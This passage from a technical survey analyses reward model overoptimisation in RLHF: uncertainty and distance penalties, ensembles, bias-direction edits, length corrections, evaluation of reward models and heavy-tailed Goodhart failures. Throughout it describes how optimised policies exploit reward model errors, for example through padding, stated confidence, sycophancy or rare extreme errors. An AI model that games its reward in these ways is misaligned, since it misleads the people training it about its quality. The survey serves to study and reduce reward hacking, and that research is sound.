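The distance penalty helped most on harmlessness. GPT-4 identified the hacked responses and also judged the policies, so a bias in its judgements could affect both results.

### Uncertain weights and unusual responses

Miao and colleagues state that their distance penalty is equivalent to pessimistic reinforcement learning in the compressed space. For the standard error used by Zhu and colleagues, the equivalence holds if each comparison pairs two independent responses from the starting model. The comparison covariance is then $2S$, and for a linear reward measured from the average response, the standard error of a score is $\sqrt{2/n}\,D_M$.

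In other cases the two penalties can differ greatly. The standard error measures how uncertain the score is, given the comparisons, and the distance measures how unusual the response is. The table shows both for a 3-unit move. The last row includes the hundred targeted comparisons described earlier as well as the original 10,000.

| Direction | Variance in ordinary responses | Mean squared difference in comparisons | Standard error of the score | Distance in standard deviations |
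|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, independent pairs | 0.5 | 1 | 0.06 | 4.2 |
| Weak, independent pairs | 0.0002 | 0.0004 | 3 | 212 |
| Formality, which varies only between prompts | 1 | 0.0004 | 3 | 3 |
| Weak, with 100 targeted comparisons | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 212 |

Formality is common in ordinary responses, so the distance penalty for it is small, even though the comparisons barely determine its weight. The targeted comparisons make the weight on the weak direction fairly reliable, but responses that use that direction remain just as unusual. Ten million ordinary comparisons would also reduce the standard error on the weak direction from 3 to 0.09 without changing the distance.

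The uncertainty estimate of Zhang and colleagues behaves more like a distance than its derivation implies, because $M$ adds up the features of individual responses without accounting for which ones people compared. This makes no difference if the responses in each pair are independent and the features average zero. For the trait of formality, however, it makes the uncertainty about 70 times too small. Their proof uses a bound for problems in which each response has its own outcome. A comparison gives one outcome for two responses, and any trait they share cancels out.

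A distance penalty can still catch errors that the standard error misses. The standard error formula assumes that the reward stays linear in the features however far the policy moves. For a response unlike anything in training, the features may no longer mean what they did, so the score may be wrong even if every weight is accurate.

### Caution: penalising features that are hard to predict

The method of Yu and colleagues, which they call caution, measures unusualness without a covariance matrix. It takes the hidden state $T(x,y)$ from a chosen layer of the frozen reward model and trains a second, lightweight network $P$ to predict it on ordinary responses from the language model. On familiar kinds of response the prediction should be accurate, and on others it should be poor. Best-of-N then selects the response with the highest

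$$r(x,y) - \kappa\,\lVert P(x,y)-T(x,y)\rVert^2.$$

The idea reverses a reinforcement learning technique that encourages exploration by giving agents a bonus for reaching states that a network predicts badly. Training $P$ requires prompts but no human labels. Scoring a response takes additional passes through the predictor and the target layers, which can run in parallel and together use about as much compute as the reward model.

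Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K training problems, then tested it on GSM8K, MATH-500 (500 harder mathematics problems) and BigBench-Hard. The table gives the highest accuracy at any $N$, followed by the accuracy at $N=512$.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
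| Reward and penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, adding the penalty raised accuracy at $N=512$ from 71.5% to 81.1% and removed most of the decline. A separate test on the same benchmark compared different relative weights on the reward and the penalty. Accuracy at $N=512$ rose from 71.2% with the reward alone to 81.0% with a weight of 0.8 on the penalty, then fell to 79.8% with the penalty alone. Training the predictor to match a random network's outputs, as in the original technique, gave an accuracy of 74.9% at best, so the reward model's own features matter to the result.

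The penalty alone beat the reward model on all three benchmarks, even though it does not measure whether an answer is right. Adding the reward model to the penalty raised accuracy by about one point on GSM8K but lowered it on MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, by half on the latter. On those two benchmarks, the reward model's ranking of 512 candidates was worse than no information. These results are good evidence that avoiding unusual responses protects against a bad reward model, but weaker evidence about what the penalty adds to a good one.

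Choosing the most typical response is a reasonable strategy in its own right, because if a language model's mistakes vary more than its correct solutions, the typical solution is likely to be correct. Majority voting works for the same reason. A penalty trained on GSM8K may also favour answers formatted like worked mathematics solutions, which would help if some of the rejected responses were garbled or lacked a clear final answer. The transfer to BigBench-Hard fits this explanation, since those tasks have little in common with school mathematics apart from the format of the answers.

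### The theory behind caution

Yu and colleagues also proved that, for linear rewards, their method selects a response whose true reward exceeds that of ordinary best-of-N by an amount that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{\log N}$. As $N$ increases, the shortfall from the best available response becomes negligible relative to that response's reward. Both results assume suitable conditions on the predictor, the target and the two rewards.

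A simple case shows where this growth comes from. Suppose that the true reward depends only on features in one subspace, where responses vary in ways the predictor has learned. Let $a$ be the true reward and $z$ a false component outside the subspace, both normal with variance 1, so that the reward model reports $a+z$. If the predictor is accurate inside the subspace and ignores everything outside it, its squared error is $z^2$, and caution selects on

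$$a + z - \kappa z^2.$$

The false part can now add at most $1/(4\kappa)$ to the score, however large $N$ is. So for large $N$, nearly all further gains in the score must come from $a$.

Ordinary best-of-N divides its gains equally between $a$ and $z$. At $N=512$, its selected response has an average true reward of about 2.2, whereas selecting on $a$ alone would give 3.0. Both figures grow like $\sqrt{\log N}$, so the gap between them does too. This explains why caution helps more as $N$ grows, but not why accuracy fell in the experiments, since independent noise of this kind only slows the rise in true reward.

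### Good responses that look unusual

Pessimism also blocks good responses that are unusual. In the case just described, suppose that $z$ is a real improvement that the predictor has never seen. At $N=512$, ordinary best-of-N would then achieve a true reward of 4.3, while selecting on $a$ alone would still give 3.0. In the two-direction example, if the true weak weight is 1, a penalty of one standard error gives a 3-unit improvement no credit.

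How much the penalty hurts on average depends, as with truncation, on how the true weights are distributed over the weak directions. A developer who knew that distribution could use the average reward it implies, so the penalty is meant for developers who don't know it.

Zhu and colleagues partly answered the objection by proving that, for problems in which the comparisons cover the best policy to a given degree, no method can improve on the worst-case shortfall of pessimistic maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor. Some loss is therefore unavoidable when the best responses are poorly covered. A less cautious method may still do better on typical problems, because the result concerns only the worst case.

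AdvPO's reference responses are meant to limit the damage. The method measures the policy's movement from good responses, so moving towards them incurs little penalty, even if they are unusual for the starting model. The references helped much more on summaries, where their quality was high, than on dialogue, where it varied. On summaries, AdvPO beat the version without references by about as much as it beat PPO, and by more than it beat per-response penalties. This suggests that being less conservative was not enough by itself. But the references were responses that people had preferred, so some of the gain may come from imitating them.

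The experiments on caution showed no net harm from avoiding unusual answers, but they are a weak test of the objection. The penalty works best when typical answers are right. If a model solves a problem in only 5% of its samples, 512 samples will almost certainly include a correct solution, and finding such solutions is one of the main reasons to draw so many. A rule that favours typical responses will tend not to select them.

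Developers could instead use the uncertainty estimate to decide what people label next, as Zhang and colleagues suggest for future work. After the hundred targeted comparisons, a 3-unit improvement would keep 2.4 of its 3 points if the fitted weight stayed at 1. A distance penalty would still block the improvement unless developers also added the approved responses to the set that defines ordinary responses.

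## Errors that the data teaches and that all models share

Truncation, shrinkage, ensembles and uncertainty penalties barely change a weight that the comparisons determine well, even if the weight is wrong because of a habit of the labellers, such as preferring longer answers.

### A precise weight with the wrong value

We can add a length direction to the two-direction example. Compared responses differ as much in length as along the strong direction, so its eigenvalue is 1. Length adds nothing to quality, so its true weight is 0, but labellers favour longer answers by half a point of reward per unit. After 10,000 comparisons, the fitted weight is about 0.5, with a standard error of 0.02. A policy that lengthens its responses by 3 units gains 1.5 points of false reward. The table compares this with a 3-unit move along the weak direction, whose fitted weight is 1.

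| Method | False reward, weak direction | False reward, length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1.5 |
| Truncation | 0 | 1.5 |
| Ridge regression | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Minimum of five bootstrapped members | −0.5 | 1.4 |
| Penalty of one standard error | 0 | 1.4 |

With a million comparisons from the same labellers, the uncertainty penalty on the 3-unit move along the length direction would shrink from 0.06 points to 0.006.

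Truncation can create a length bias. Suppose that labellers care only about how informative an answer is, but that length and informativeness have a correlation of 0.98 across the compared pairs. If both have a variance of 1, the direction in which they rise together has an eigenvalue of 1.98, and the direction in which one rises as the other falls has an eigenvalue of 0.02. A rule that keeps 99% of the variance drops the second direction. The weights should be 1 on informativeness and 0 on length, but both become about 0.5, so the reward model rewards padding even though the labellers did not. Ridge regression with the same penalty as before mostly avoids this, because it keeps 98% of the weight along the second direction.

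### Shared error and disagreement

Afrin and Shihab analyse how much of an ensemble's error averaging can remove. They write the score that member $j$ gives a response as

$$r_j(x,y) = q(x,y) + b_j(x) + e_j(x,y),$$

where $q$ is the true quality and $b_j$ is an offset that depends only on the prompt. The remaining error $e_j$ averages zero over the candidate responses. Suppose that each $e_j$ is the sum of an error $c$ that all members share and an independent error $u_j$ of the member's own. With $J$ members and no differences between their offsets, the variance of the mean error and the average disagreement $D$, the variance of the scores around their mean, are

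$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \operatorname{Var}(c) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u).$$

Adding members reduces only the second part of the mean error. Disagreement depends only on the members' own errors, so it can be close to zero while the shared error is large, as in the length example.

If every member's error has the same variance and the average correlation between errors is $\rho$, the ensemble reduces the variance as much as

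$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent members would. Five members with an error correlation of 0.6 count as $5/3.4$, or about 1.5. Ten such members count as 1.6, and no number of them can count as more than $1/0.6$, or about 1.7. In a test with four reward models, Afrin and Shihab measured an effective size of about 1.5.

The formula also applies to the five bootstrapped members in the earlier example. Along the weak direction, half the variance of each member's error comes from the error in the fitted weight, which all five share. Their errors therefore have a correlation of 0.5, and the five members count as 1.7 independent ones. Their mean has an error variance of 1.2, slightly higher than the variance of 1 for a single model trained on all the comparisons.

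Shared error also limits how much an ensemble helps under best-of-N. If the ensemble's mean error is normally distributed with variance $v$, then, apart from the prompt's offset, the selected response's score exceeds its quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\log N}$ on average. For $N = 32$ and members whose errors have variance 1, the bound is 2.6 for one member, 2.2 for five whose errors have a correlation of 0.6, and 1.2 for five whose errors are independent. The bound also holds for other distributions if their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $v$. Rare but extreme errors, which a long search is likely to find, break that condition.

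### Why scores cannot reveal a shared error

The proof that an ensemble cannot detect its shared error takes one line. Choose any function $h(x,y)$ that averages zero over the candidate responses to each prompt, add it to the true quality and subtract it from every member's error:

$$(q+h) + b_j + (e_j - h) = q + b_j + e_j.$$

Suppose every reward model in an ensemble adds half a point per unit of length above the average. The models are right if people value length that much, but they overrate long answers if people are indifferent to length. The scores are the same in both cases, as is anything calculated from them, including their mean, minimum and variance, so only evidence from outside the ensemble can distinguish the two. The same holds for the high scores for lists that survived in the ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues.

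The outside evidence could be a check of the final answer, new ratings from more careful people, or a stronger reward model. A stronger model has errors of its own. If these are independent of the members' errors and have variance $\tau^2$, using that model to measure quality adds $\tau^2$ to every member's variance and to every covariance between members, just as a shared error would. Afrin and Shihab measured the effective size of 1.5 against a held-out reward model, so the true effective size may be higher.

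They show that two outside measures can correct for this. The method calculates the members' errors separately against each measure, then takes the covariance between the two sets of errors. If the two measures' errors are independent of each other and of the members' errors, the added noise drops out of the covariance. But if an outside measure also overrates long answers, subtracting it from the members' scores hides the shared error by cancelling it.

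Two measures of the same quality with independent errors are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The second correlation could not be negative if the models met both conditions.

### An audit of 31 ensembles

The shared error is measurable on problems with checkable answers. Afrin and Shihab used SmolLM2-360M, a very small open language model, to generate 32 candidate answers to each of 320 GSM8K problems. They formed all 31 possible ensembles from five reward models and kept 120 problems for the final test.

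At $N = 32$, the five-member ensemble selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single members did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Its overestimate of the selected answer's quality was also 0.107 smaller, on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1. The ensemble therefore clearly reduced false reward but improved the answers only a little. Five other rules, including the minimum, an uncertainty penalty and choosing the best single member, did not select correct answers at a significantly different rate from the plain mean. The test could detect only large differences, because just 3% of the candidates were correct and 59% of the problems had no correct candidate.

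### Removing a direction found from examples

A developer who already suspects a particular bias can find its direction from labelled examples, whatever its eigenvalue. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, collect responses that have a trait and matching responses that lack it. They subtract the average feature vector of the second group from that of the first and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction $p$, which they remove from every feature vector:

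$$\phi_{\text{null}} = \phi - (p^{\top}\phi)\,p.$$

Because the reward head is linear, this null-space projection has the same effect as replacing $w$ with $w - (p^{\top}w)\,p$. It truncates a direction chosen for what it represents. If $p$ is exactly the length direction in the example, the projection removes all 1.5 points of false reward.

The edit can overshoot if the two groups of examples also differ in quality. Suppose the reward model's weights are 1 on quality and 0.5 on length, and $p$ has components of 0.28 along quality and 0.96 along length. The edit leaves weights of 0.79 on quality and −0.23 on length. The reward model has lost about a fifth of its sensitivity to quality and now favours shorter answers.

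Fein and colleagues tested the method on five reward models. To measure length bias, they used GSM8K problems with a concise correct answer, a verbose correct answer and an incorrect answer. An unbiased reward model would rank each correct answer above the incorrect one equally often. An older model based on DeBERTa favoured the verbose answer. Newer models tended to favour the concise one, which Fein and colleagues attribute to training data that developers had curated against length bias. The projection narrowed these gaps without lowering accuracy on concise answers.

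The projection also reduced two other biases. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers had lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%, and the projection recovered some of this loss. The position of an answer in a list of options had affected the scores of all five models, and the projection significantly reduced that effect in three of them. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench, fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after edits for length, position and hedging together.

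The length edit also worked when the reward models were used to select among candidate responses. With 64 candidates for each AlpacaEval prompt, the average size of the correlation between reward and length within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the length-adjusted win rate improved with four of the five reward models. On GSM8K, the accuracy of the selected answers rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. Fein and colleagues had to find a new length direction from AlpacaEval responses for the AlpacaEval test, so a direction found on one kind of text may not suit another.

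### Biases that resist a linear edit

The projection did not fix sycophancy, measured here as a higher score for agreeing with the user. Fein and colleagues kept only questions that a reward model answered correctly without a hint, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models gave the wrong suggestion the highest score in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing an agreement direction could not reduce this without causing other problems, such as less agreement with users who were right. A single direction seems to encode agreement with both right and wrong users, so a linear edit cannot separate the two.

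Stated confidence partly fits this pattern. A good reward model should prefer an answer marked "high confidence" only when the answer is correct. Removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between the confidence level the model preferred and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. Removing only half of each component avoided the drop in the second model. The directions evidently contained useful information as well as bias.

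All five reward models also gave higher or lower scores to text that resembled the output of particular language models. The correlations between score and resemblance averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Fein and colleagues say a linear edit will not fix this bias either, because style is entangled with content.

### Editing the reward head with pairs that fooled it

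*HARVE* derives its directions from the reward model's mistakes. Its benchmark has 1,203 pairs, each with a good response and a "hacked" one that contains a planted flaw, such as an invented authority or a missing caveat. Most pairs concern law, policy and compliance. For these, lawyers drafted or revised the good responses, and GPT-5-mini rewrote them to include a flaw while keeping the length almost equal.

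The method starts with the three or four professional categories in which a reward model does worst.

1. In each category, find the training pairs in which the hacked response scores higher.
2. Average the feature differences, hacked minus good, over those pairs and scale the result to length 1.
3. Compute the matrix $P$ that projects onto the span of these directions.
4. Replace the reward head $w$ with $w - \alpha P w$.

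Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the reward head's component in that span, and any higher value reverses it. The values selected for the eight reward models ranged from 1.1 to 2.5, so the edited reward heads penalise the hacking directions.

On test pairs from the edited categories, the good response scored higher more often. The average gain was 24 percentage points according to the individual results, although the text gives 21.1. Fine-tuning on the same examples mixed with general preference data gained about 7 points. In the other categories, five models improved and three declined by up to 1.9 points. On the hard pairs of RM-Bench, the average gain was 5.3 points, but almost half of the total came from one model. $\alpha$ was chosen partly using RM-Bench results, so this is not an independent test.

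The hacking directions involved more than presentation. Removing them in full raised accuracy in the edited categories by an average of 16.7 points, while removing only a general style direction lowered it by 0.8 points.

*HARVE* includes no test of the edited reward head under best-of-N or reinforcement learning. Such a test matters because a reversed weight gives the policy something new to exploit. For example, if the edited head penalises missing caveats, a policy could gain false reward by adding needless ones.

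### Penalising named shortcuts during training

A developer can also name the suspected shortcuts before training. In PRISM, the method of Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, simple rules measure a response's length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates traits such as sycophancy. Writing $\Phi_k$ for the value of shortcut $k$, the training loss is

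$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_w - r_l - \lambda_1 K\big)\big] + \lambda_2\sum_k \operatorname{corr}(r,\Phi_k)^2,$$

$$K = \sum_k \alpha_k \exp\!\Big(-\frac{(\Phi_k(y_w)-\Phi_k(y_l))^2}{\omega_k^2}\Big).$$

The weights $\alpha_k$ add up to 1, and each $\omega_k$ sets how quickly similarity falls as the values move apart. $K$ is close to 1 when the two responses have similar shortcut values and close to 0 when they differ. Subtracting $K$ raises the margin required on well-matched pairs, which gives them more influence on training. The effect is small because $\lambda_1$ never exceeds 0.1, so the gradient from a perfectly matched pair with equal scores grows by at most 5%. The correlation penalty acts on the shortcuts directly and probably accounts for most of the overall effect.

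Ye and colleagues derive $K$ from the theory of kernels that stay the same when a response becomes longer or more flattering. But the $K$ in their loss does change with those traits, so the theory only motivates the loss.

An accurate reward can correlate with a shortcut. Suppose quality and length both have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. A perfectly accurate reward then has a correlation of 0.5 with length. To remove this correlation, the reward model has to subtract half a point per unit of length, and a policy can then gain false reward by writing less. The problem is worse for helpfulness, which Ye and colleagues include among the measured traits, because a good reward should increase with helpfulness.

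With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 87.0% for GRM and 83.6% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model. Its rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy on RM-Bench. But its accuracy was only 46.9% on that benchmark's hard pairs, where the worse response has the more elaborate style. Style could therefore still outweigh content despite the near-zero correlations. Ye and colleagues also report higher win rates for policies trained with DPO and for best-of-8 selection, though choosing among eight samples optimises the reward only lightly.

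### Length corrections under selection

A length correction can appear to work on a fixed dataset and still fail when the reward model selects responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) tested a published method that fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. Across five reward models on AlpacaEval, the method reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037.

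That figure pools responses to different prompts, whereas best-of-N compares responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, reward correlated negatively with length in all four of the strongest reward models after the correction, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before. A length bias therefore remained, but it now favoured short answers. On GSM8K, the correlation was positive in all four and stronger than before. Under best-of-N, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval fell with two reward models and rose with the other two, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points with one.

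Suppose, for example, that length varies as much between prompts as within them. Prompts that call for longer answers receive higher rewards, by one point per unit of length, but length has no effect on the reward within a prompt. The pooled slope is then 0.5. Subtracting this length trend from the reward removes the pooled correlation but leaves a slope of −0.5 within every prompt, so best-of-N, which had no length bias before the correction, now favours short answers.

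Both studies have the same lead authors, Fein and Lamparth, and the method that failed here competes with their own projection. The projection did better, although it too lowered the win rate with one of the five reward models.

### When one correction strengthens another bias

Correcting one bias can also lead the policy to exploit a different one. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a strong reward model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to each prompt. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens and ran each setting with four random seeds.

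| | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of knowledge did not change. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the level of the starting model, so the penalty caused the decline. Lamparth and colleagues attribute the decline to optimisation shifting from length to confidence. Expressing doubt takes words, and reward models tend to give it low scores. But a short answer leaves less room to work out a fact, and the experiment does not separate these two causes.

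They also proved that no score on a fixed dataset can rule out such failures. In their construction, the proxy reward is the sum of length, confidence and quality, while the true reward is quality alone. The correction removes length from the proxy. For normally distributed features with variance 1, this changes the optimal policy's average quality by $-\rho/\beta$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between length and quality in the starting model's responses and $\beta$ is the KL penalty. With $\beta = 1$, the correction lowers quality by half a point if $\rho = 0.5$ and raises it by half a point if $\rho = -0.5$. The same formula gives the change in average confidence, using the correlation between length and confidence. These changes in quality and confidence do not affect the scores on the fixed dataset, even if it records the true quality of every response.

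To tell a successful correction from a harmful one, a developer has to measure both quality and the other suspected biases in responses from the optimised policy. None of the 30 published works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported enough of this evidence. If the fixed dataset consists of samples from the starting model, a developer can instead estimate the optimised policy's averages by weighting each sample by $e^{r/\beta}$, much as Higuchi and colleagues do in training. This estimate is imprecise when the KL penalty is weak.

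## How the methods are tested and compared

Researchers judge these methods by their accuracy on held-out comparisons, the quality of their uncertainty estimates, gold reward under optimisation, and answer checks or human judgements. The same reward models can rank differently on different measures.

### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

Held-out accuracy takes the least compute to measure because it requires no policy training. But it averages over ordinary pairs, and in the two-direction example a reward model with a large false weight was about as accurate as a perfect one.

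Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested how well such measures predict the result of training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO nine times, each time using a different reward model to choose the training pairs. They then put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between answers from two anonymous models, and collected 12,190 votes. The best predictor of a policy's rating was its reward model's accuracy on earlier votes from the same site. They report a correlation of 0.77 for their benchmark, while RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings.

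With nine policies, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95, even before allowing for the many measures Frick and colleagues tried. The earlier votes and the final ratings came from the same kind of user, so a shared taste in style could explain part of the correlation. DPO trains on a fixed set of responses, so the policies had little opportunity to exploit errors in the reward models. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that different measures might work better with reinforcement learning.

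Accuracy also depends on where the test responses come from. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models on different mixtures of responses from an existing dataset and from the policy's starting model. The reward model trained only on the existing dataset correctly ranked 76.2% of that dataset's pairs, but only 58.7% of pairs from the starting model. The one trained only on the starting model's responses correctly ranked 63.0% of the dataset's pairs and 66.0% of the starting model's. The first would score higher on a benchmark of existing responses, but Razin and colleagues found that reward models of that kind were poor guides for training and tended to cause reward hacking.

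### Quality of the uncertainty estimates

For methods that penalise uncertainty, one can also test whether the estimated uncertainty matches the actual errors. *RewardUQ* compares four methods in this way:

- an ensemble of small networks that read the same frozen features
- an ensemble of low-rank adapters
- dropout, which switches off random parts of the features and measures how much the score changes, in a model trained with DPO
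- a Bayesian linear head, which calculates uncertainty from the comparison covariance plus a ridge term

The comparison used three training datasets and models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, some of which were already reward models, and tested the results on RewardBench. Each method puts an interval around every score, and a ranking counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. Write $a$ for accuracy, and $C_T$ and $C_F$ for the shares of pairs that a method ranks confidently and correctly, or confidently and wrongly. The main score is

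$$\frac{C_T}{a + 0.2(1-a)} - \frac{C_F}{(1-a) + 0.2a}.$$

For a method with 80% accuracy, one confident mistake cancels about 2.3 confident correct rankings.

The Bayesian linear head had the highest score in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it after training on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 62,000 comparisons. Both methods keep the features frozen. They did much better when the base model was already a reward model, and did worse than the other two methods when it was a general language model.

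*RewardUQ* also measures calibration. The error in the bounds was below 0.01 for the models examined, but this measure penalises only bounds that exclude the observed frequency, so an interval from 0% to 100% would have zero error. The main score partly corrects for this, since wide intervals produce few confident rankings.

Another weakness of the intervals is that they treat the errors in two scores as separate. If two responses are equally formal, an uncertain weight on formality widens both intervals but cannot change which response ranks higher.

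The comparison leaves out policy training so that the details of PPO or DPO do not obscure the quality of the estimates, but this also hides the uncertainty that matters most for reward hacking. In the two-direction example, each direction contributes a standard error of 0.02 to the score difference of an ordinary pair. A method that ignored the weak direction would give a standard error of 0.02 instead of 0.028, and few tests would detect the mistake. After a policy moved 3 units along the weak direction, the same method would give a standard error near zero instead of 3.

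### Gold reward and the strength of the search

Gold reward experiments measure what happens after optimisation, and they require few enough resources to track gold reward throughout optimisation. The main limitation is that the gold reward model may make the same errors as the proxy, especially if both come from the same pretrained model or were trained on the same comparisons. A second gold model from another family gives a partial check, although all reward models may share some biases.

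The result also depends on how strongly the experiment optimises the reward. Best-of-N can make a response at most $N$ times as likely as it was under the reference model. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), which compares best-of-N with reinforcement learning for image generation, gives the corresponding limit for the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, which is a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ when the reward is either 0 or 1. For $\beta = 0.05$, this is about 485 million.

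This difference matters for rare traits. In the earlier example, one response in 45,000 had a trait that the reward model overrated by 3 points, and the exact solution with $\beta = 0.2$ raised the share of responses with that trait to about 99%. Best-of-512 would select such a response about 1% of the time, so an experimenter could easily miss the problem.

Frick and colleagues suggest that choosing the best of 32 samples shifts the distribution about as much as PPO does. That may hold for light training, but the most heavily optimised policy of Stiennon and colleagues reached a KL divergence of 250, whereas the usual formula gives 2.5 for best-of-32.

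### Checking the answers that score highest

Mathematics problems with known answers and programming problems with unit tests need no gold reward model, but they cover only tasks with checkable answers. People can judge other tasks, though this costs more and they may share the biases of the original labellers.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use checkable answers to find out which reward models will fail under best-of-N. They rank the responses to each prompt by score and write $Q(u)$ for the average true quality at percentile $u$, with $u$ running from 0 to 1. The expected quality of the selected response is then

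$$V_N = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du.$$

The factor $Nu^{N-1}$ puts more weight on the top of the ranking as $N$ grows. For $N = 64$, nearly half of the selected responses come from the top 1%. If quality in that top 1% dropped by 0.5, the average over all responses would fall by only 0.005, but the average over best-of-64 selections would fall by 0.24. Gui and colleagues also proved that $V_N$ can turn downwards only if $Q$ does.

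Their diagnostic, the tail excess, is the average of $Q$ over the top-ranked responses minus the average over all responses. A negative value means the top-ranked responses are worse on average than randomly chosen ones. The diagnostic uses the scores only to rank responses, so rescaling the rewards does not affect it, but it requires correct labels for a sample of responses.

Gui and colleagues applied it to 13 reward models on five tasks, using the responses and correctness labels that Frick and colleagues had published. Only six of the 65 combinations of model and task had a negative tail excess, all on MBPP+, a set of short programming problems. With one reward model, the share of correct programs peaked at $N = 2$ and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at $N = 32$. With three others, any selection lowered the share, by 7.6 to 17.1 points at $N = 32$.

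They then used half the data to choose a limit on $N$ and the other half to test it. The tail excess predicted where a limit would help, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.983 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). The area for ordinary ranking accuracy was 0.972, a difference within sampling error. Unlike ranking accuracy, the tail excess also indicates which values of $N$ are risky. In the six failing combinations, the limit raised accuracy by 9.2 points over best-of-32, about the same gain as from a softer selection rule that did not always take the top response.

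These results are more reassuring than those of Yu and colleagues, who found that accuracy on GSM8K fell under best-of-512. In a separate test with 256 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Gui and colleagues found no statistically supported decline on GSM8K with any of four reward models. The language models, reward models and sample sizes all differed, so neither result establishes how common the failure is.

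The diagnostic cannot detect failures in parts of the ranking that the sample is too small to reach. Frick and colleagues also mostly excluded prompts with fewer than 10% or more than 90% correct responses, so the published responses cover few problems where the right answer is rare. A penalty on unusual responses would be most likely to do harm on such problems.

### Whether regularisation adds anything to a KL penalty

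A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, while regularising the reward model changes the direction in which it moves. This difference matters in the earlier example where the comparisons came from a different model. The reference model's responses had a variance of 1/2 along the strong direction, whose true weight was 1, and a variance of 1 along the weak direction, whose true weight was 0.

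Suppose that the reward head has the correct strong weight and a weak weight of $a$. The optimal policy shifts by $1/(2\beta)$ along the strong direction and $a/\beta$ along the weak one. If $D$ is the resulting KL divergence, then

$$D = \frac{1+2a^2}{4\beta^2}, \qquad \text{true gain} = \frac{1}{2\beta} = \sqrt{\frac{D}{1+2a^2}}.$$

At a given $D$, the gain depends on $a$ but not on $\beta$, so no choice of KL penalty can make up for the false weight. The table gives the true gain as a percentage of what a perfect reward model would achieve at the same KL divergence. Its last column covers the case where the weak direction does matter.

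| Reward head | Weak weight used | True weak weight 0 | True weak weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unregularised | 1 | 58% | 100% |
| Ridge | 0.5 | 82% | 94% |
| Truncated | 0 | 100% | 58% |

Regularisation can therefore improve on a KL penalty, but only if it removes more false weight than true weight. With a strong KL penalty, $D$ is small, so the absolute benefit is small too. Hahami and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about ensembles.

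Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted much like early stopping and widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, so they set it to zero in their other reinforcement learning runs. Coste and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that KL penalties and reward model ensembles can work together, since their cautious ensembles needed a penalty only a twentieth as strong as a single reward model did.

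A method can change how quality varies with KL divergence without preventing overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) plots win rate against KL divergence for methods such as DPO, with and without a length correction. The correction changed the curve but did not reduce overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

### When a KL penalty cannot limit the damage

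Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential in $t$.

Suppose that the chance is $t^{-3}$. A policy could give responses with errors above $t$ a total probability of $3/t$ and otherwise behave like the reference model. It would gain at least about 3 points of false reward on average, at a KL divergence of about

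$$\frac{3}{t}\log\frac{3/t}{t^{-3}} = \frac{3}{t}\log(3t^2).$$

The KL divergence is 0.045 for $t = 1{,}000$ and less than 0.0001 for $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. The policy can keep the false reward while reducing the KL divergence almost to zero by making the exploited errors rarer and more extreme. With normally distributed errors, the same strategy would have a KL divergence of about $1.5t$.

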